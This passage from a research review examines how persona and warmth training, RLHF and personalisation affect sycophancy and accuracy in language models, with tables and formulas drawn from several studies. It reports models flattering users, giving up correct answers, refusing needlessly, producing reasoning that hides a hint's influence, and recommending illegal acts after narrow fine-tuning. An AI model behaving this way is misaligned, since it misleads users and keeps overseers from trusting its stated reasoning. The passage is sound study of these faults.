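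However, an adapter trained on a character with no unusual traits changed the rate of mistaken apologies almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. The training process itself had an effect, as with the original replies in the experiment by Shi and colleagues.

Cheung and Yang improved safety by making the users disagreeable rather than the assistant, so their finding need not conflict with the jailbreak result. The adapters' definition of agreeableness also includes altruism, which could explain why a more agreeable assistant complies with fewer harmful requests.

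### Training for role play

Some developers train a model to play many characters instead of giving it one lasting character. *The Chameleon's Limit* found that this training made simulated populations cover fewer real personalities. Its effect on reasoning depends on the data and the test.

*RoleCDE* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B to make decisions as their assigned roles would. Scores on GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA stayed close to those of the original models with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Llama's score fell moderately on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

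*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a series of role-playing models for games that lost some general abilities, such as tool calling (operating other software), after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, despite several precautions. The developers attribute the decline to training data that came almost entirely from one fictional world, a problem similar to the mismatch that Shi and colleagues blame for their losses. If this is right, training on more varied material might prevent the damage without weakening the characters.

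Here too, performance depends on the strength of the training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that added a reward for a chosen trait during DPO. As the researchers increased this reward's weight, the trait became stronger and performance on a set of general tasks fell roughly linearly.

Reasoning can also make role-playing worse. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) tested 17 models and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning was more likely to lower role-playing scores on four of six benchmarks. Part of the paper's explanation is that reasoning makes prose formal and structured, which suits few characters. This is a conflict over style, and it doesn't show that playing a character makes a model's reasoning worse.

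### When a narrow change spreads

Ibrahim and colleagues cite results showing that training a model on bad advice can also cause emergent misalignment, as in the insecure-code experiments described earlier. The model can end up recommending illegal acts or expressing disturbing views.

Training a model on harmless traits can also change its other traits. Maiya and colleagues had each model repeatedly choose which of two traits to express, from a list of about 150, and ranked the traits by how often the model chose them. Training on the loving character raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The trained models also avoided opposing traits such as arrogance, although the character descriptions focused on desired behaviour.

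A shift in the whole character could also explain why training on warm but accurate replies makes a model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warm language often goes with a reluctance to contradict people. Training on warm language would then make a character with that reluctance more likely, even if the examples contain no false statements. Cheung and Yang's work fits this explanation, since their data showed warm speakers facing blunt and sceptical users, but neither study tests it directly. The change also spreads much less than in emergent misalignment, since the warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before.

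### Faults, traits and model sizes

The evidence is uneven across faults, and most of it concerns warmth.

| Fault | Character or training | Models | How well the experiments isolate the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra errors in written answers | Warmth | 8B to 70B, and GPT-4o | Fairly well for Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, less well for GPT-4o, poorly for small models |
| Sycophancy | Warmth | 8B to 70B, and GPT-4o | Fairly well, but the effect is smaller than the headline figure |
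| Sycophancy | Agreeableness | Llama 8B | Poorly, because a neutral adapter had nearly the same effect |
| Wrong multiple-choice answers | A character meant to mislead | 4B to 8B | Well, but the errors are part of the character |
| Needless refusal | Agreeableness | Llama 8B | Moderately, in one model |
| Motivated reasoning | None | None | Not tested |

Warmth is therefore the only ordinary, well-meant trait with good evidence of harm to accuracy in larger models. None of these studies gave the written tests to models trained for humour, curiosity or a poetic style, so the same conclusion can't be drawn about those traits. GPT-4o is the only commercial assistant in the table and dates from 2024, so the size of the effect in current assistants is unknown.

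Researchers could also easily test a trained character for motivated reasoning. The measure *M*, from the example of the keen cyclist and the flawed traffic study, works equally well for a trained character if they replace the "no persona" condition with a model trained the same way on a neutral character.

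## Sycophancy and its link to persona

Warmth training made models more sycophantic, but assistants without it also agree with mistaken users. The assistant persona could be the cause, since a helpful character may be reluctant to contradict people. The cause could also be the reward used in preference training or the text the model learned from earlier. These explanations overlap, because supervised fine-tuning usually introduces the assistant persona and preference training then refines it.

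### Why researchers suspected human preferences

In 2022, Perez and colleagues showed that dialogue models echo users' stated views. A year later, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested. They also examined the preferences that such assistants learn from and found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

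Many later papers therefore blamed RLHF for sycophancy. But finding a bias in the preference data doesn't show how much of a model's sycophancy the bias causes, because the model may have been sycophantic before RLHF.

### From a rater's bias to a model's answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when biased ratings will make a model more sycophantic. They considered questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and divided the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that don't.

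Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. By the Gibbs formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*βr*) and rescales the results. If *m*(agree) and *m*(correct) are the averages of exp(*βr*) over the two kinds of answer, and *Z* is the average over all answers, the new share is *p* × *m*(agree) / *Z*. Subtracting *p* gives

change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × [ *m*(agree) − *m*(correct) ] / *Z*

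Agreement therefore increases only if *m*(agree) is larger than *m*(correct). Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), the increase is small if the model almost never agrees at the start. Suppose agreeing answers all earn 0.1 more reward than correcting ones, and *β* is 30. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 90% of the time afterwards, while one that agreed 0.1% of the time will reach only 2%.

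When *β* is small, whether agreement rises or falls depends on which kind of answer scores higher on average, but when *β* is large, a few very high-scoring answers can decide the direction. Suppose all correcting answers score 0.1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 0.3. Correcting answers score higher on average, and at *β* = 1 agreement falls from 30% to 29%. At *β* = 30, it rises from 30% to 95%.

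The difference in reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, since only these can train a reward model to score one kind higher than the other. The reward gap for such a pair is again ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)], where *s* is now the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. Averaging this gap over the pairs gives the average advantage of agreement.

Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction. Nine pairs with a 55/45 split in favour of agreement add 0.2 each. A tenth pair, in which only 5% prefer the agreeing answer, subtracts 2.9 and outweighs them all. (This assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly. If it doesn't, the bias has to exceed a margin that grows with the error.)

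Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, since that person holds the misconception.

They tested whether real reward models score agreement above correction. For each factual question on which the user was mistaken, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

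The theory predicts the direction of change correctly, but the same result implies that optimising the reward should reduce sycophancy on most of these questions. The overall effect depends on how large the changes are in each group. In the paper's only such comparison, the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the model it started from.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer to a user with a false belief:

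*λ* = max( 0, (1/*β*) ln [ *m*(agree) / *m*(correct) ] )

In the example where agreement earns 0.1 more, the penalty is 0.1. The researchers haven't trained a model with this penalty, and doing so would require a reliable detector of agreement. The penalty also only keeps sycophancy at its level before RLHF, so any sycophancy the model had learned earlier would remain.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

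Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how much a model has learned by then. They tested saved versions of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks:

- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputes the model's answer, sometimes with invented citations. The score is the rate at which the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.
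- The opinion test by Perez and colleagues presents a user who describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often it picks the user's side, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT scores replies to people seeking advice, for example on whether they validate the person's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
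|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
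| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. The largest late increase was in OLMo's score on opinions, which rose 11.7 points during a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Bias in human ratings doesn't obviously explain that increase.

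The base models' high scores should be read cautiously. In half of the SycEval trials, the base model's prompt ends with "Revised Answer:", which suggests that the answer ought to change. On the opinion test, a base model given a conservative's description of himself may simply continue in a conservative's voice. That would be ordinary text prediction, which doesn't require an assistant persona that tries to please the user.

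Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. Fine-tuning data and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three models, and preference data scored higher in the third, OLMo. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets.

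Datasets about personas tended to score higher than others on the sycophancy direction. This is only tentative evidence that persona training is linked to sycophancy, because the highest-scoring texts also contained many words such as "glad" and "fun", and the direction may therefore partly reflect a cheerful tone. In OLMo, adding the direction to the activations hardly increased sycophancy in written replies. In all three models, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so preference training pushes models the way Sharma and colleagues described.

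The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues explain when optimising a reward increases agreement, and Yang and colleagues measure how much it increased in three models. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8% of the time before preference training, so there was little room for an increase. If the reward also favours correcting the user on most factual questions, the theory would predict a small or negative overall effect.

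Human preferences could still be the original source of the sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data came from commercial models that had been through preference training, so a new model may inherit their sycophancy by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

The most relevant result for the persona is that validation and indirectness on ELEPHANT rose sharply in all three models during supervised fine-tuning, when they learn to be assistants. The base models already tended to accept questionable premises. The increase fits the idea that the assistant is a character who reassures people, and warmth training confirms that the tone of fine-tuning data can affect sycophancy. But here too, comparing stages can't separate the persona from everything else that fine-tuning teaches.

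### Agreeable and disagreeable characters

If sycophancy is part of the persona, changing the persona should change how sycophantic the model is. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 275 personas to 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The personas ranged from a trauma therapist to a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing factories. Each persona responded to 4,950 prompts on 33 topics. In each prompt, a user states an opinion, such as that schools should abolish grades, and asks for agreement. Full agreement scored 1, partial agreement or partial disagreement scored 0.5, and full disagreement scored 0.

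The researchers measured agreeableness by having each model rate every persona on 40 questionnaire items about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users significantly more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. Yet in the same nine models, the average persona agreed with users less than the generic assistant did. The table shows average agreement scores for six of the 13 models.

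| Model | Generic assistant | All personas | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Both results can hold because the correlation compares personas with one another, while the drop compares them with the assistant. In Llama, the line that best fits the personas is

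agreement = −0.11 + 0.35 × agreeableness

where agreeableness runs from 0 to 1. Even a persona with the maximum score would have a predicted agreement of 0.24, well below the assistant's 0.36. Llama's default character is thus readier to agree than any persona on that line. One likely reason is that a therapist or a financier has opinions of their own, whereas a generic assistant has little to set against the user's.

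Gemma 3 1B was the clear exception, since its personas agreed much more than its assistant. Agreement rose very slightly with personas in Yi 6B and GPT-OSS 20B, and Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything in both conditions. Gemma, Yi and Qwen also gave the personas very similar agreeableness ratings, so they may have portrayed little difference in character. GPT-OSS distinguished them, and its more agreeable personas agreed slightly less.

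The correlations make the effect look larger than it is. In Llama, where the correlation was strongest, the two halves differ by only 0.08. The abstract lists an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of up to 2.33, but the largest in the results is 1.28.

A bigger problem is that the score measures agreement, which isn't always sycophancy. A therapist who agrees that grades harm children may be stating her own view, and a financier who disagrees may be stating his. If the opinions in the prompts tend to suit gentle people, agreeable personas will score higher without flattering anyone. The remedy is to present each opinion and its opposite to the same persona:

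sycophancy = *P*(agrees with the opinion) + *P*(agrees with its opposite) − 1

A persona that agrees 90% of the time that streets should be car-free, and 10% of the time that they shouldn't, scores 0 because its view is consistent. A persona that agrees with those two statements 80% and 70% of the time scores 0.5. Shah and colleagues don't describe any such pairs of opposing statements.

Their other measure, the Trait-Truthfulness Gap, multiplies the difference between a persona's score and the assistant's by 1 plus the persona's agreeableness. It doesn't take into account whether an answer is true. If two personas both score 0.2 below the assistant and their agreeableness is 0.9 and 0.1, their gaps are −0.38 and −0.22, so the more agreeable one looks more truthful even though both agreed equally often.

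### When the model knows who is asking

A prompt can also describe the user instead of the model. Commercial assistants increasingly store information about their users, which a sycophantic assistant could use to please them. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) invented 500 users with random ages, jobs, personalities and other traits. Nine models answered the same prompts with and without one of these profiles, and a judging model compared the two replies.

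Each figure in the table is the share of comparisons in which the personalised reply showed more of a given quality, so 50% means no difference.

| Setting | Emotional validation | Hedging | Acceptance of the user's framing | Openness to the user's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice (250 questions) | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% | – |
| Moral judgement (250 posts) | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% | – |
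| Debate (100 topics) | – | – | – | 70.4% |

Personalised advice was gentler but more often questioned how the user had framed the problem. In debates, where the model first argued for an assigned position and the user then agreed or disagreed, a user profile made the model more open to the user's view. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes a model more independent as an adviser and less independent as a peer. In a test on one model, basic demographic facts about the user had an effect but irrelevant neutral text did not, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result.

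However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the role, because the adviser and the peer received different questions and the judge assessed them on different qualities. In moral judgements, which are also a form of advice, personalisation changed neither the framing nor the assignment of blame. The profiles were also random, so a challenge to the user's framing isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. For example, a model told that someone is anxious may attribute their problem to anxiety when it has another cause. A fairer test would put the same question to the model as an adviser and as a peer, and judge both replies on the same scale.

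In longer debates, one Qwen model defended a position through ten rounds of objections. Knowing the opponent's profile did not significantly change how often the model switched sides, but it switched significantly more often when the opponent also used details from the profile as personal experience in the arguments. The same happened when the model had to defend a user's long-term goal against a short-term wish. Some of this may be a reasonable response to testimony, because those opponents offered apparent evidence that the others didn't.

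### What reasoning removes and what it hides

When a model works through a problem before answering, its reasoning may reveal that the user is wrong. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six older models on about 3,000 questions with correct answers and about 3,000 without. They added a hint towards a particular answer, either from the user ("I think the answer might be") or from a Stanford professor. Each model answered both directly and with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often a hint towards a wrong answer made the models abandon a correct one.

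| Model | User's hint, direct | User's hint, reasoning | Professor's hint, direct | Professor's hint, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

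Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the models and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the models were more sycophantic on questions with no correct answer, such as moral dilemmas, though reasoning usually reduced sycophancy on those questions too.

To see when the models adopted the hinted answer, the researchers decoded the three smaller open models' internal states at ten points in the reasoning. The lean towards the hinted answer often grew or shrank along the way, so the hint had not settled the outcome at the start. When reasoning led a model away from a bad hint, the text usually didn't mention the hint.

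When the models still gave the hinted answer, their reasoning could make it look better supported than it was. On questions with correct answers, the models most often argued for a different answer, or for none, and then abruptly gave the hinted one. Less often, they made up facts or miscalculated. On questions without correct answers, they mostly listed the hinted option's advantages and left out its drawbacks. The reasoning was about as long and complex as it was without a hint, so a reader couldn't easily spot the hint's influence from the style.

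Feng and colleagues call such reasoning deceptive, but models also miscalculate without a hint, so an error alone doesn't show a motive. The one-sided arguments are closer to motivated reasoning, except that they support the user's conclusion rather than one that suits the model's persona. They also narrow the viewpoints a user sees. For example, someone who suggests that car-free streets are a good idea could get a careful argument for them that doesn't mention the shops that might lose customers.

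### One view for each user

Sycophancy complicates every measurement of viewpoint range that pools an assistant's answers to different people. Suppose residents are split 50/30/20 among three positions on car-free streets, and each tells an assistant their position before asking what it thinks. If the assistant always agrees, its pooled answers will match the residents' split exactly, with an effective number of positions of 2.8, but no resident will hear a view other than their own.

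Comparing the pooled range with the range for a single user exposes the problem. If *Y* is the assistant's position and *U* is the user's, then

exp(*H*(*Y*)) / exp(*H*(*Y* | *U*)) = exp(*I*(*Y*; *U*))

The assistant that always agrees has a pooled range of 2.8 and a range of 1 for each user, so the ratio of pooled to per-user range is 2.8. An assistant that picks its position at random in the same proportions has a range of 2.8 both pooled and for each user, so its ratio is 1.

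Collecting preferences from both sides of a dispute won't necessarily prevent mirroring. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favour agreement with the user whichever side the user takes. A reward model can then learn to reward agreement with either view.

Researchers have measured parts of this. The closest test in the work by Yang and colleagues is the one on opinions, in which two models sided with the user about 72% of the time as base models and 93.5% of the time as finished assistants. If users are evenly divided and the model is equally ready to agree with either side, the range pooled across users is 2 positions at both stages, but the range for each user falls from at most about 1.8 positions to at most about 1.3. These figures are rough, partly because the test discards replies that take no clear side, and those may be the ones that present both sides.

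ELEPHANT contains a more direct test of mirroring, with 1,591 pairs of posts that describe the same personal dispute from opposite sides. If a model clears both narrators of blame, its answers match what each narrator wants to hear. The ELEPHANT scores in the table above don't include this test, so they don't show at which stage of training mirroring appears.

Assistants don't always mirror the user. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 192 invented messages in which a user describes their own manipulative or callous behaviour and seeks approval. About 90% of the replies corrected the user. Mirroring is harder to detect on questions with several defensible answers, because no single reply looks wrong.

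In a full test, users who favour positions A, B and C, and one who states no view, would ask an assistant the same contested question. The test would record which position each reply endorses and how many it explains. An assistant that agrees with every user but always explains the other two positions would still be sycophantic, but each user would see all three positions.
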